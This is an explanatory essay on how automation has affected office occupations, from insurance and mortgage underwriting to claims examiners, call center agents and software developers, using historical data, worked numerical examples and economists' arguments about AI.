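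Payroll clerks are harder to classify. Software does the calculation, employees enter their own hours, and a company can hand the whole process to an outside firm, which suggests the occupation would disappear. But someone has to sort out missed shifts, disputed overtime and mid-month moves to another state, and in many companies that is still the payroll clerk. The law requires employers to pay people correctly and withhold the right tax, but it does not generally require a particular kind of worker to do it.

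Payroll clerks look more like bookkeepers than keyers in the exceptions they handle, and so far they have held up better than either. They lost about 11% of their jobs between 2000 and 2025, while bookkeepers lost 28%. The bureau expects payroll clerks to lose another 15.9% in only ten years. The occupation could shrink that much without vanishing, because software that settles more of the exceptions could still leave enough work for a smaller number of full-time clerks. A company could also give the remaining cases to its bookkeeper or personnel office, which would end the separate job of payroll clerk even though people still did part of the work.

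## What happened when earlier office systems automated judgment?

The machines that changed telephone, typing and bookkeeping work mostly connected calls, copied text or added figures. Underwriters, by contrast, decide whether an insurer should cover an applicant or a lender should grant a loan, and on what terms. Insurers began using computers to make some of these decisions in the 1960s, and mortgage lenders did so on a large scale in the 1990s. Their experience is the closest historical test of what happens to an office job when a machine takes over some of its decisions.

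In both industries, software could decide a case only after someone had turned the decision into a rule. Programmers could write down what experienced underwriters already did, or statisticians could derive a rule from records of which past customers had made claims or failed to repay. Standard applications then no longer required judgment in the strict sense, and people continued to decide the cases the rule did not settle.

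### How insurers put decisions into software

In the early 1960s, an underwriter of individual policies read each application and decided whether to accept it at the ordinary price, charge more or refuse. Much of this depended on experience and rules of thumb, which beginners learned by working under senior colleagues. In 1964 George Hogeman told the Society of Actuaries that Aetna had begun underwriting by computer. Staff punched the essential data from each application onto one card and sent the cards to the computer in batches. Each card held eighty characters, which was enough for an age, an amount and some codes, but not for a doctor's letter.

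In the 1970s the life insurer Equitable introduced a Computer Assisted Underwriting System (CAUSE) in four phases. According to *Implementation of Computer Assisted Underwriting*, the company first showed that the system would work and pay for itself, then tried to limit the "future shock" of underwriters confronting computers. Next it changed its procedures so that managers could monitor decisions. Finally it cut the manual input and the cost of running the computer.

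The rules could be simple. A car insurer might accept any driver between 25 and 65 who has had no accidents in three years, and refer everyone else to an underwriter. In PropertyCasualty360's *Look, But Don't Touch* (2005), Jeff Chookaszian of the consulting firm McKinsey explains that newer systems kept such rules separate from the customers' data, which made the rules easier to maintain.

Software could also set the price. As van Zyl (2004) explains in a Canadian trade magazine, the price depends mainly on how likely the customer is to claim and on the value and risk of the property. Suppose 5% of a group of drivers claim each year and the average claim is $6,000. The insurer needs $300 from each driver to cover the claims. If credit records show that 4% of one half claim and 6% of the other, the average cost per driver is $240 in the first half and $360 in the second. A rival that prices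 the two halves separately will attract the safer drivers, and the first insurer will lose an average of $60 on each of the others. Once some insurers used scores based on credit history, competition pushed the rest to do the same.

Insurers automated some types of policy sooner than others. American insurers assessed car policies one customer at a time for more than a century after the first sale in 1897. PropertyCasualty360 (2013) reported that manual processing of car policies had become the exception at many companies, and the consultant Deb Smallwood expected home insurance to follow.

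### What happened to the insurance jobs

Barbara Baran studied the insurance industry for the 1987 volume on women and office technology that Hartmann edited. She found that computers made jobs more skilled in many ways but left workers with less chance of moving up. She expected the number of clerical jobs to fall, with the least-skilled workers losing most.

Automation can make clerical jobs more skilled while reducing clerks' chances of promotion. *Automation of America's Offices*, a 1985 Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, found that in some industries software had taken over tasks that fell between clerical and junior professional work. In insurance, a senior clerk might have checked simple applications against the company's manual and later become an underwriter. Once software did the checking, the remaining clerks could handle more of each case, but the job that had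 led to promotion was gone. The loss mattered especially to women and minorities, because some organizations had opened these routes to them only within the previous decade.

Employers could arrange the remaining work in different ways. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that databases could let a clerk take over interesting tasks that had belonged to professionals. Four insurance case studies in Appelbaum and Albin's *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work* show that companies could use computers to divide work into narrow tasks, to combine tasks and let staff make more decisions, or to do some of each, much as Cabot Bank did on its two floors.

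Digital Insurance's *Hard-Dollar Savings* reports an estimate by the consulting firm Celent that suggests which jobs were most exposed. The estimate is for a hypothetical life insurer that issues 40,000 policies a year and automates its underwriting.

| | Support staff | Underwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Policies handled per person per year | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Staff before automation | 11 | 33 |
| Staff no longer needed | 9 (80%) | 13 (40%) |
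| Salary and benefits per person | $39,000 | $65,000 |
| Yearly payroll saving | $346,667 | $866,667 |

Under a consultant's assumptions, which are not counts from a real company, the insurer would have to issue five times as many policies to keep all its support staff, and about two-thirds more to keep all its underwriters. Underwriters still account for most of the saving because there are more of them and they cost more, so a firm has good reason to automate their work even if it can remove only part of it.

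Experienced underwriters were left mainly with the harder cases, and some insurers gave them software for those too. Fireman's Fund, a California insurer, installed a system that prompted underwriters with the key questions to ask. Insurance & Technology reports that the company's decisions became more consistent and that it saved $12 million in the first year by paying out less in claims relative to premiums. The result is encouraging, but claims vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to underwriting.

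### How a credit score works

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. To design the score, a statistician takes thousands of past loans and compares what the lender knew about each borrower at the time, such as missed payments or existing debts, with whether the borrower repaid. The facts that best predicted repayment get the most points. The lender's computer scores a new applicant by adding up the points for each fact.

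On an invented scale, a score of 600 means that 15 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 40 points doubles those odds:

borrowers who repay per default = 15 × 2^((score − 600)/40)

| Score | Borrowers who repay per default | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 15 | 6.3% |
| 640 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 680 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 720 | 120 | 0.8% |

The lender then chooses a cutoff score. If it earns $2,000 on each repaid loan and loses $40,000 on each default, it breaks even when 20 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, which corresponds to a score of about 617. Managers still have to judge how large the losses will be, but they do so once for all applicants instead of once for each.

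### One mortgage accepted and one referred

According to Duke University's history of mortgage lending, mortgage underwriters have applied much the same principles since the early twentieth century, but their procedures have changed greatly since the 1960s. In 1996 the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, described underwriters as struggling with paperwork and under heavy pressure to keep costs low, volume high and defaults under control.

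Two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy mortgages from lenders, so before making a loan, a lender wants to know whether they will buy it. Freddie Mac introduced its automated system, Loan Prospector, in 1995, and Fannie Mae soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. In a typical transaction, according to ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002), the lender or broker enters information about the borrower's credit, the loan and the property, and the service evaluates it and reports whether Freddie Mac would buy the loan.

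The table shows two applications scored with invented points. The credit score in the second row comes from a credit bureau and has its own scale, while the total uses the scale in the previous table.

| | Application A | Points | Application B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 600 | | 600 |
| Credit score | 740 | +70 | 640 | +10 |
| Monthly debt payments | $2,160 of $6,000 income (36%) | +20 | $2,250 of $5,000 income (45%) | −10 |
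| Loan compared with home's value | $160,000 of $200,000 (80%) | +30 | $190,000 of $200,000 (95%) | −15 |
| Total | | 720 | | 585 |

Application A easily passes the 617 cutoff, and about 120 such borrowers repay for each one who defaults. About 12 borrowers like applicant B repay for each one who defaults, so the software refers application B to a person. Freddie Mac calls these results "Accept" and "Caution". According to Homebuyer.com's summary of the *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, an "Accept" loan has a streamlined approval process and leaves the lender with less liability.

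A "Caution" loan needs a full manual review. The underwriter considers the borrower's credit record, ability to repay and property, separately and together, because several moderate weaknesses can add up to a serious one. For application B, she might find that the form left out regular overtime pay, or that the missed payments all date from one illness. She then has to document why these facts outweigh the weaknesses.

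The points also let an applicant's strengths offset his weaknesses. According to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), one major negative often ruled an applicant out under manual underwriting, whatever else was in the file. Suppose a third applicant has A's credit score and down payment but B's debts. A manual guideline that capped debt payments at 36% of income would reject him. Under the points system he scores 690, which corresponds to about 71 borrowers repaying for each default, and he passes.

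### Were the automated decisions better?

Lenders adopted the systems quickly. ALTA reports that nine companies used Loan Prospector at first, more than 350 lenders a year later, and more than 14,000 lenders and brokers by 2002. By then, according to Credit Slips, about two-thirds of U.S. home mortgages went through an automated system. Dial telephones took about three times as long to reach a similar share of Bell's customers. Lenders could connect to a central service without new equipment in every customer's home, and they had a strong reason to use a system run by the company that would buy their loans.

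The clearest benefits were faster decisions and cheaper processing, both of which Credit Slips lists. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Freddie Mac executive Schnare says that cutting up-front costs by even $400 would increase the number of African Americans who qualify for a mortgage by 8%. Schnare also says that underwriters still looked at rent and utility payments when an applicant had no credit history, so people continued to handle these cases.

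There is also evidence that the software predicted defaults better than manual underwriters did. Inside Mortgage Finance covered a study that concluded Loan Prospector was better than manual underwriting at getting minority borrowers into homes. The study's explanation is that a lender who predicts defaults more accurately can be more lenient without taking more risk overall. Suppose manual underwriters approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 18 of them default, a rate of 3%. A system that ranked applicants better might approve 800 with 24 defaults, which is still 3%.

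The Freddie Mac Foundation sponsored that study. In *Automated Underwriting*, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), all Freddie Mac employees, also credit the systems with significant benefits to mortgage originators. Independent evidence deserves more weight, though Freddie Mac's interest doesn't make the findings wrong.

Automating mortgage underwriting in the 1990s changed lending decisions as well as speeding them up. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated existing manual guidelines, while Loan Prospector came with new statistical rules, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of faster processing. In *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024) find that Loan Prospector increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 18%, and that places where lenders adopted it early had an early housing boom.

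The boom also makes the new rules harder to judge. When house prices rise, a borrower in trouble can often sell the house and repay the loan, so a lenient rule looks safer than it would in a falling market. If the rule helps raise prices, its early results will make it look better than it is. A mistake in a shared system affects lenders everywhere at once, rather than only the loans one underwriter handles.

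### When staff overruled the software

An underwriter could approve an application that the software had referred, but she had to document her reasons, and the lender did not get the protection from liability that came with an "Accept". This gave her a reason to follow the software even when she had good grounds to disagree.

They also made it difficult to tell how good the underwriters' decisions were. Suppose the underwriters approve 20 of 100 referred applications like B, and one borrower defaults. That 5% default rate is lower than the 8% that B's points imply, so the underwriters seem to have chosen well. But if each of the 20 borrowers had an 8% chance of default, one or none would default just over half the time. Nobody would know whether the 80 rejected applicants would have repaid. A fair test would randomly assign similar applications to staff who may overrule the software and staff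 who may not, and would grant some loans that both groups would have refused.

### Underwriters and loan officers today

Insurance underwriters and loan officers still exist as occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a small decline for underwriters from 2025 to 2035 and slight growth for loan officers, who evaluate loan applications or recommend approval.

| | Insurance underwriters | Loan officers |
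|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 125,500 (2025) | 321,090 (2023) |
| Projected change, 2025 to 2035 | −4% | +1% |
| Projected openings a year | 6,800 | 17,100 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $81,370 | $76,690 |

The number of insurance underwriters has held up better than forecasters expected. *Job Outlook for Insurance Underwriters*, a reprint of an earlier official forecast, lists 104,100 jobs in 2016 and predicts a loss of 5,400 by 2026 as software makes more of the decisions. Instead, the 2025 count was 21% higher than in 2016. The two figures come from different editions of the official guide, so changes in method may explain part of the rise, but there is no sign of the predicted fall. The job site CareerCast had ranked underwriters sixth among the most endangered occupations of 2016. According to Carrier Management (2017), its researchers thought software would let other employees take over the work.

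Underwriters' median pay fell by roughly 7% after inflation between 2010 and 2025. The bureau's archived *Insurance Underwriters* gives a median of $59,290 in May 2010. The 2025 figure is 37% higher, but consumer prices rose by about 47% over the same period.

Employment figures for loan officers are harder to interpret because the Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts loan underwriters, mortgage agents, payday loan officers and collection analysts under that title. Lenders could have cut the people who judged applications and hired more people to find borrowers without much change in the total. Changes in typist employment are hard to see in the 1950 census for the same reason, because it counted typists with secretaries.

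As in bookkeeping, software took over the ordinary cases in insurance underwriting and left the exceptions to the existing occupation, which survived. But bookkeeping clerks became fewer and better paid, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when machines take the easier tasks, while underwriters apparently became more numerous and lost ground on pay. Perhaps the software also took over some of the expert part of underwriting by telling staff what to ask and what to charge. This cannot be established from the figures alone, because pay also depends on who holds the jobs and how quickly salaries catch up with inflation.

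### Did the beginners' work go first?

Software first handled the simplest applications, which are useful training for new underwriters. By 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment saw the steps between clerk and professional disappearing. Celent expected the share of jobs lost to be twice as large among support staff as among underwriters.

The official guides also suggest that it has become harder to enter the occupation without a degree. The edition with the 2010 pay figures said that employers preferred graduates, but that insurance experience and strong computer skills might be enough. The current edition says that underwriters typically need a bachelor's degree. Software may not be the reason, since employers in many fields have raised their requirements.

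None of this shows that junior underwriters' jobs disappeared. The official count does not separate junior from senior staff, and the bureau still expects thousands of openings a year. There is stronger evidence that clerks lost a way to become underwriters, while graduates could still enter the occupation from outside.

### Decisions with a recorded outcome

Insurers and lenders automated decisions that were unusually easy to learn from. The main facts fit on a form, there were few possible answers, and after some years the company knew whether the customer had made a claim or defaulted. It could then check its rules against thousands of similar cases. Among insurers, automation went furthest in personal car insurance, where policies are numerous and similar.

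Much of the judgment in other office jobs leaves no record of whether it was right. A bookkeeper who forgives a customer's disputed $60 does not find out what would have happened if she had insisted on payment, and nobody keeps a file on whether a secretary put the right callers through. Developers cannot build the equivalent of a credit score for decisions like these, but current AI models can attempt them without one. The survival of underwriters is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because the older software could not attempt most of the cases it left to them.

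## Which of the features that protected jobs still protect them against AI?

Secretaries, bookkeepers and underwriters kept their occupations because machines left them work that nobody could reduce to rules. Programmers had to spell out each step in advance, and even statistical software could only refine a formula that somebody had chosen. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of a medical program that diagnoses from ten facts about a patient and cannot detect that an eleventh matters. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". People can recognize a friend in a baby photograph, for example, without being able to explain how. Modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to explain the work first.

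AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, now do a good deal of office work this way. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) describes software that reviews photographs of damaged cars and homes, estimates repair costs and summarizes medical files of several hundred pages. The insurer Lemonade says that by the end of 2025 its chatbot took 96% of first reports of a loss, and automation handled about 55% of all claims. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers a CLARA Analytics product for complex injury claims. The company calls it "an end-to-end AI workforce", but this description does not show how well the product works.

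### The exceptions in the June accounts

The best predictor of whether an office occupation survived was whether its workers handled their own difficult cases. The paint wholesaler's June accounts had four such cases, and an AI agent can now work on the first three. It can write to the customer who withheld $60, ask for a photograph of the damaged goods and compare it with the delivery record. It can read the mechanic's invoice and apply the accounting rule for a new engine. It can ask the owner what he bought for $310 at the department store, though he still has to answer, as he did when the bookkeeper telephoned. A person still handles the fourth, taking responsibility for the figures, because a tax office or a bank wants someone to hold to account.

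Bookkeeping survived as an occupation because bookkeepers moved from copying to checking, and then to handling exceptions. Each move required another task that machines could not do. If AI handles the exceptions too, bookkeepers have no obvious task to move to.

Autor and Thompson reply that people have always underestimated how much new work would appear. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They use the term "lump of expertise fallacy" for the belief that there is only so much new expertise to learn. But they accept that new expertise usually benefits people other than those whose skills have lost value. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect new occupations, but it gives little reason to expect that those occupations will help bookkeepers.

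### Taxi drivers and proofreaders

The case that the old pattern will hold for AI is based on expertise. Autor and Thompson argue that AI's effect on an occupation will depend, as before, on which tasks it removes. Their slides for a March 2026 lecture compare two occupations between 1980 and 2018.

| | Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Proofreaders | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of what technology took over | Knowing the streets | Laying proof and copy side by side | n/a |
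| Change in jobs | +249% | −60% | +49% |
| Change in hourly pay after inflation | +16% | +44% | +20% |

Satellite navigation removed the expert part of taxi driving, so many more people could do it. The number of drivers grew mostly after 2000, when it multiplied by about two and a half. Ride-hailing apps also made taxis easier to order, so extra demand probably explains part of the increase. Proofreaders, by contrast, lost the easy part of their work, so fewer people could do what remained, and it paid better.

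Autor and Thompson expect AI to have both effects, sometimes within one occupation. For a senior software engineer, AI writes the routine code and leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing that code was the expert part of the job, so beginners' pay should fall while more people without deep technical skills enter the field. In medicine, AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners do work now reserved for doctors.

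Proofreaders moved to a task that AI can also do. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) quotes Autor as saying that proofreading used to mean spell-checking and is now "about helping people write". Chatbots do this for anyone who asks. Taxi drivers face a similar problem, because once software can find the route, their main remaining task is driving.

The theory assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do, and AI puts that assumption in doubt. Autor acknowledged at Stanford that his data stop in 2018 and cannot fully predict what AI will do. He and Thompson describe a second future, in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people and human labor loses its scarcity value. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

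### Will analysis outlast clerical work?

Economists who study AI often separate prediction from judgment. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) use "judgment" for decisions whose goal nobody can write down as code. Suppose an insurer can investigate a suspicious claim for $400, and a manager decides that offending an honest customer is as bad as losing another $200. If investigating a false claim would save $6,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about 10%. AI estimates the chance of fraud. Choosing the $200 figure is judgment, but one manager can choose it once for all claims, much as a lender chooses one cutoff for a credit score.

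Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb agrees that a machine with enough data can learn to predict people's judgment too. He thinks people will keep a role because their wants change and many of an organization's goals are unspoken. He describes the head of AI at a large healthcare organization, who hears at least twenty sales proposals a week and accepts one or two. The man knows which decisions his colleagues will give up and who has the power to resist, but few organizations need many people to do that job.

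Deming draws the line elsewhere. In his Forked Lightning essay of October 2024, he expects clerical jobs to end but doubts that AI will replace people who analyze information to improve decisions. He gives two reasons:

- People reason well from very little data, while AI models do best where their training included many examples. People who know when to overrule AI could therefore do better than either would alone.
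- Business decisions are often strategic. The best place for a new store depends on what a competitor is planning, and a model that reasons from its training data is never fully up to date. If both companies use the same AI, the one with the better person in charge wins.

The second reason is partly outdated, because current models can search for news and prices while they work. The part about strategy may still hold, but it protects the person in charge, who could manage with far fewer analysts. As for the first reason, Autor and Thompson point out that teams of people and computers beat either alone at chess only briefly, until computers improved enough to do better without help.

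Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He had been a junior member of that staff under President Clinton, tracking data and drafting memos, reports and speeches. He believes that AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95% of that job. The rest was helping Joseph Stiglitz on trips, including finding him a new tie after a spill.

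This is one economist's opinion of a workplace he knows well, and he reports that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to it. If he is right, analysis that ends in a document is about as exposed to automation as filing. He expects people to keep the work of briefing the president, testifying to Congress, arguing in meetings and building coalitions. That work is closer to the tact of Robbins's secretaries than to Deming's analysis. An AI agent can also hold a conversation, so this work is safe only while the other participants insist on dealing with a person.

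It is too early to tell whether these features protect clerical jobs against AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on measures of how much of their work AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it.

### Jobs in which every task has to go right

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) makes a formal argument for that view. In an O-ring job, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad task spoils the whole result, so output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

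Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each is *a* times the hours she spends on it. If a machine does *k* of the tasks at quality θ, she divides her time among the others, and output becomes

θ^k × [*ah*/(*n* − *k*)]^(*n* − *k*)

The table uses five tasks and a forty-hour week. Eight hours on a task gives a quality of 1, and so does the machine.

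| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 1.67 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | none | n/a | 1.00 |

Output rises more than sixfold although the machine is no better than she was. The machine would need a quality above 5 to beat her at the last task, because she now spends the whole week on it. Partial automation can therefore raise her pay, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many jobs will be lost.

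The result depends on extra hours producing better work. Seth Benzell, one of the interviewers on Justified Posteriors, doubted that a doctor who no longer had to diagnose would become kinder to patients. Goldfarb replied that doctors would have more time for patients, but he accepted that other people might be better suited to the new job. If extra hours do not improve quality, the worker handles more cases, and employment depends on demand.

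The model also implies that jobs may disappear suddenly. Imas points out that a firm gains much more from automating the last task in a job than the first, because it can stop paying the worker only when every task is automated. One reader of his essay concluded that office workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose their value.

Links between tasks can also favor automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes AI taking over a run of neighboring steps as one block, with gains only once the AI is good enough to make long runs worthwhile. Managers at Cabot Bank gave each clerk whole accounts because overdrafts and stop-payment orders were linked. If an agent can handle every step, the same links are a reason to give it the whole account. Interdependence may delay the change and then make it larger, as at AT&T.

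### Customers with their own agents

Typists lost their work when writers could easily type for themselves, although typing still took the writers time. An AI agent saves most of that time, so a customer needs neither the skill nor the hours to do the work. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that consumers have begun sending agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, and that insurers are allowing this under certain conditions. Guardian Life's technology chief warned in Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026) that agents had already begun calling insurers.

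Customers' lack of skill therefore gives jobs little protection now. Their position still prevents them from approving their own insurance claims or auditing their own accounts, however good their AI agents are, because someone else has to make those decisions. This keeps insurers and auditors in business, but they could use AI to make the decisions.

### Laws that require a person

Legal accountability does not depend on what machines can do, so AI progress alone cannot remove it. Legislators are adding to it in health insurance. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that state legislatures are moving from general AI rules to specific ones for insurers' decisions about whether to approve or pay for treatment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) examines federal and state protections for patients when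 insurers use AI to make these decisions.

Insurers that fear lawsuits over AI also have a reason to employ people who can explain their decisions. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise customers who are suing insurers to demand the data used to train the AI. They argue that software designed to optimize payouts could help prove bad faith, meaning that the insurer did not treat its customer fairly.

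How many jobs the law protects depends on what it requires. Most of the work remains if a qualified person must read the file and decide, but only a few minutes of it remain if a person just has to approve the result. A law can also bar the machine without requiring anyone to hire a person, as happened with California's court reporters. Legislators and courts can change these rules.

### Demand when little labor is left

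Growing demand can still add jobs while people do part of the work, as it did for factory weavers. Under the earlier formula, if people keep 1% of the work and the machine costs a tenth as much as the labor it replaces, demand needs an elasticity of about 2.1 to keep the number of jobs steady. If the machine costs a hundredth as much, 1.2 is enough, because the product's price falls further. Very cheap AI therefore makes demand a stronger protection until people have no tasks left, after which growth in demand no longer adds jobs.

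### One insurance claim, handled in two ways

A claims examiner decides whether an insurer should pay a claim, and how much. Suppose a homeowner claims $9,400 for a flooded kitchen, under a policy that covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak. The examiner reads the policy, studies the photographs and the plumber's report, decides what caused the flood, sets the payment and explains it to the homeowner. If this takes two hours, an insurer with 1,000 claims a day needs 250 examiners.

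In the first arrangement, AI collects the evidence, estimates the repairs and drafts a letter. The examiner checks the file, perhaps calls the plumber, and decides. According to the trade press, insurers want this arrangement (Davis 2026, *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*). Green (2026), in *Claims AI's safest first win*, recommends starting with evidence and leaving decisions to people. In the second arrangement, AI decides and the examiner has three minutes to sign.

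| | AI drafts, examiner decides | AI decides, examiner signs |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's time per claim (assumed) | 48 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Examiners for 1,000 claims a day | 100 | 7 |
| Exceptions | Examiner settles the doubtful cause | AI settles it |
| Expertise | Needed more, since the easy steps have gone | Hardly used |
| Interdependence | One person sees how cause, coverage and payment fit together | AI sees it, and a person only interrupts the sequence |
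| Could the customer do it alone? | No, because the insurer is paying | No, but the insurer does not need an examiner either |
| Legal accountability | Examiner can explain the decision | Examiner's name is on it |
| Demand | Depends on accidents and storms | Depends on accidents and storms |

When AI does the drafting, exceptions, expertise and interdependence still favor keeping examiners. The insurer needs 60% fewer of them, so the occupation shrinks but survives, as bookkeeping did, though beginners may find it harder to enter. In *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?* (Snape, 2026), a claims chief says technology could speed up adjusters' development while raising the standard for new recruits.

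When AI makes the decisions, the same three features favor automation. The number of examiners falls by 97%, far more than the 80% decline that counts as vanishing, and the last seven remain only because of the law. Cheaper processing will not help employment much in either arrangement, because it doesn't cause more damage, such as flooded kitchens. Bad weather might, and an individual insurer can also grow. Claims Journal reports that State Farm plans 3,000 more claims jobs, although TechSpot cites a 21% fall in national claims employment in the year to May 2026.

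The examiner's skills don't determine which arrangement she gets. For now, AI errors are one reason to choose the first arrangement. Ahmad Jackson, a former claims worker at a major insurer, told Wired that AI there often put claims in the wrong category and wrote faulty summaries, which adjusters then had to fix. He was describing a system from about 2025, and the work of correcting AI errors will end if AI stops making them.

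### Is signing without checking a lasting job?

A real check is worth paying for only while the AI makes enough mistakes. Suppose a half-hour check costs an insurer $20 and catches half of all errors, and the average error costs the insurer $3,000. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, each check saves an average of $30 (0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000). At 1%, it saves $15, which is less than the check costs. As AI improves, insurers therefore have less reason to pay for checking, even though some customers still receive wrong decisions. They have even less reason to check for underpayments, which cost the customer money but cost the insurer nothing unless somebody complains.

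A three-minute signature costs $2 and catches almost no errors. The insurer buys it to satisfy a rule or to have somebody to blame. Such a job can last for years if the rule does, but the employer would save money by ending it and has little reason to pay well, since anyone with the right license can sign. Customers may also blame the signer for the machine's mistakes because, according to TechSpot, they often do not know that AI caused them. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models a related loss, in which automation makes work less meaningful to people before it removes their jobs. In the model, employers fully compensate workers for this loss only if wages are free to adjust.

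Insurers could also have people check a few claims properly. If an insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, spending two hours on each of 5% of them would take 100 hours, or about thirteen examiners, nearly twice as many as signing every claim would need. Unlike signing every claim, these checks would show how often the AI is wrong. The job would be more useful and would probably last longer, but it would still involve only a twentieth of the original work.

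The checkers would need to know how to examine a claim, which most examiners have learned on the job. Autor and Thompson observe that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect apprenticeships, simulators and arrangements like medical residencies to provide that experience if the expertise is valuable enough. An insurer could train checkers on old claims whose outcomes it knows, but one that needs checkers only for their signatures has no reason to pay for the training.

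## What has AI done so far to jobs made of judgment?

Office workers began using generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists now have almost four years of employment records to compare with the histories of operators, typists and bookkeepers. None of the occupations they have studied closely has collapsed. But fewer young people are entering jobs where AI can do most of the work, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

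### Call centers

A call center agent's job is much like a typist's in a typing pool. Many agents spend most of the shift answering one kind of question and pass difficult callers to a supervisor, and a chatbot can give customers a good share of those answers.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the world's call center workforce is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The estimates come largely from people's public career profiles. Of the 70 quarterly estimates since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT appeared they have stalled or fallen while other office jobs kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely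 cause. The comparison cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes that affect only call centers, such as companies moving customers to websites and apps.

In the Philippines, a center of the industry, the industry association counted 1.68 million workers in contact centers and related outsourcing in 2025, about 60,000 more than the year before. The economist J.C. Punongbayan cites this count in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also reports rising employment overseas and quotes an economist who thinks AI is fueling the expansion.

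These counts can all be right. The Philippines takes work from the rich countries where the decline began, so it can gain jobs while the world loses them. The Philippine figure also includes other outsourced office work and ends in 2025, while Revelio's steepest drop came in 2026. Punongbayan warns that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The association has cut its 2028 target for the whole outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, which Punongbayan attributes partly to the original plan being too ambitious.

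He also cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a company could handle the same calls with 13% fewer staff (1 − 1/1.15), and would need 15% more calls to keep its whole staff. An assistant that suggests answers is a modest form of automation, but the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50%.

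Call center agents resemble typists in their tasks, but so far they have lost a smaller share of their jobs. Their numbers fell 5.3% in two and a half years, or about 2.2% a year. At that rate, it would take more than seventy years to lose four-fifths of the jobs. But the number of American typists also fell slowly at first, by about 2.9% a year between 1982 and 1995, and then far faster, so a slow start is weak evidence that losses will stay small.

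Half of the call center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs end up in other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7 to 13%. Revelio counts everyone who changed jobs, including people who left by choice, so these figures do not measure what happens to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

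### Software developers

AI has changed software development more visibly than any other office occupation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, reports that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The engineers increasingly tell Claude what to write, then review the result.

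Those two figures together do not establish that the engineers write less code. A tenth of 45 is 4.5, so people could be writing more than four times as much code as they did in 2024 and still account for under 10% of the total. More likely, the company now produces a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Either way, the amount of code is now a poor measure of the amount of work. Most employers are probably some way behind Anthropic, which sells Claude and has unusual expertise in using it.

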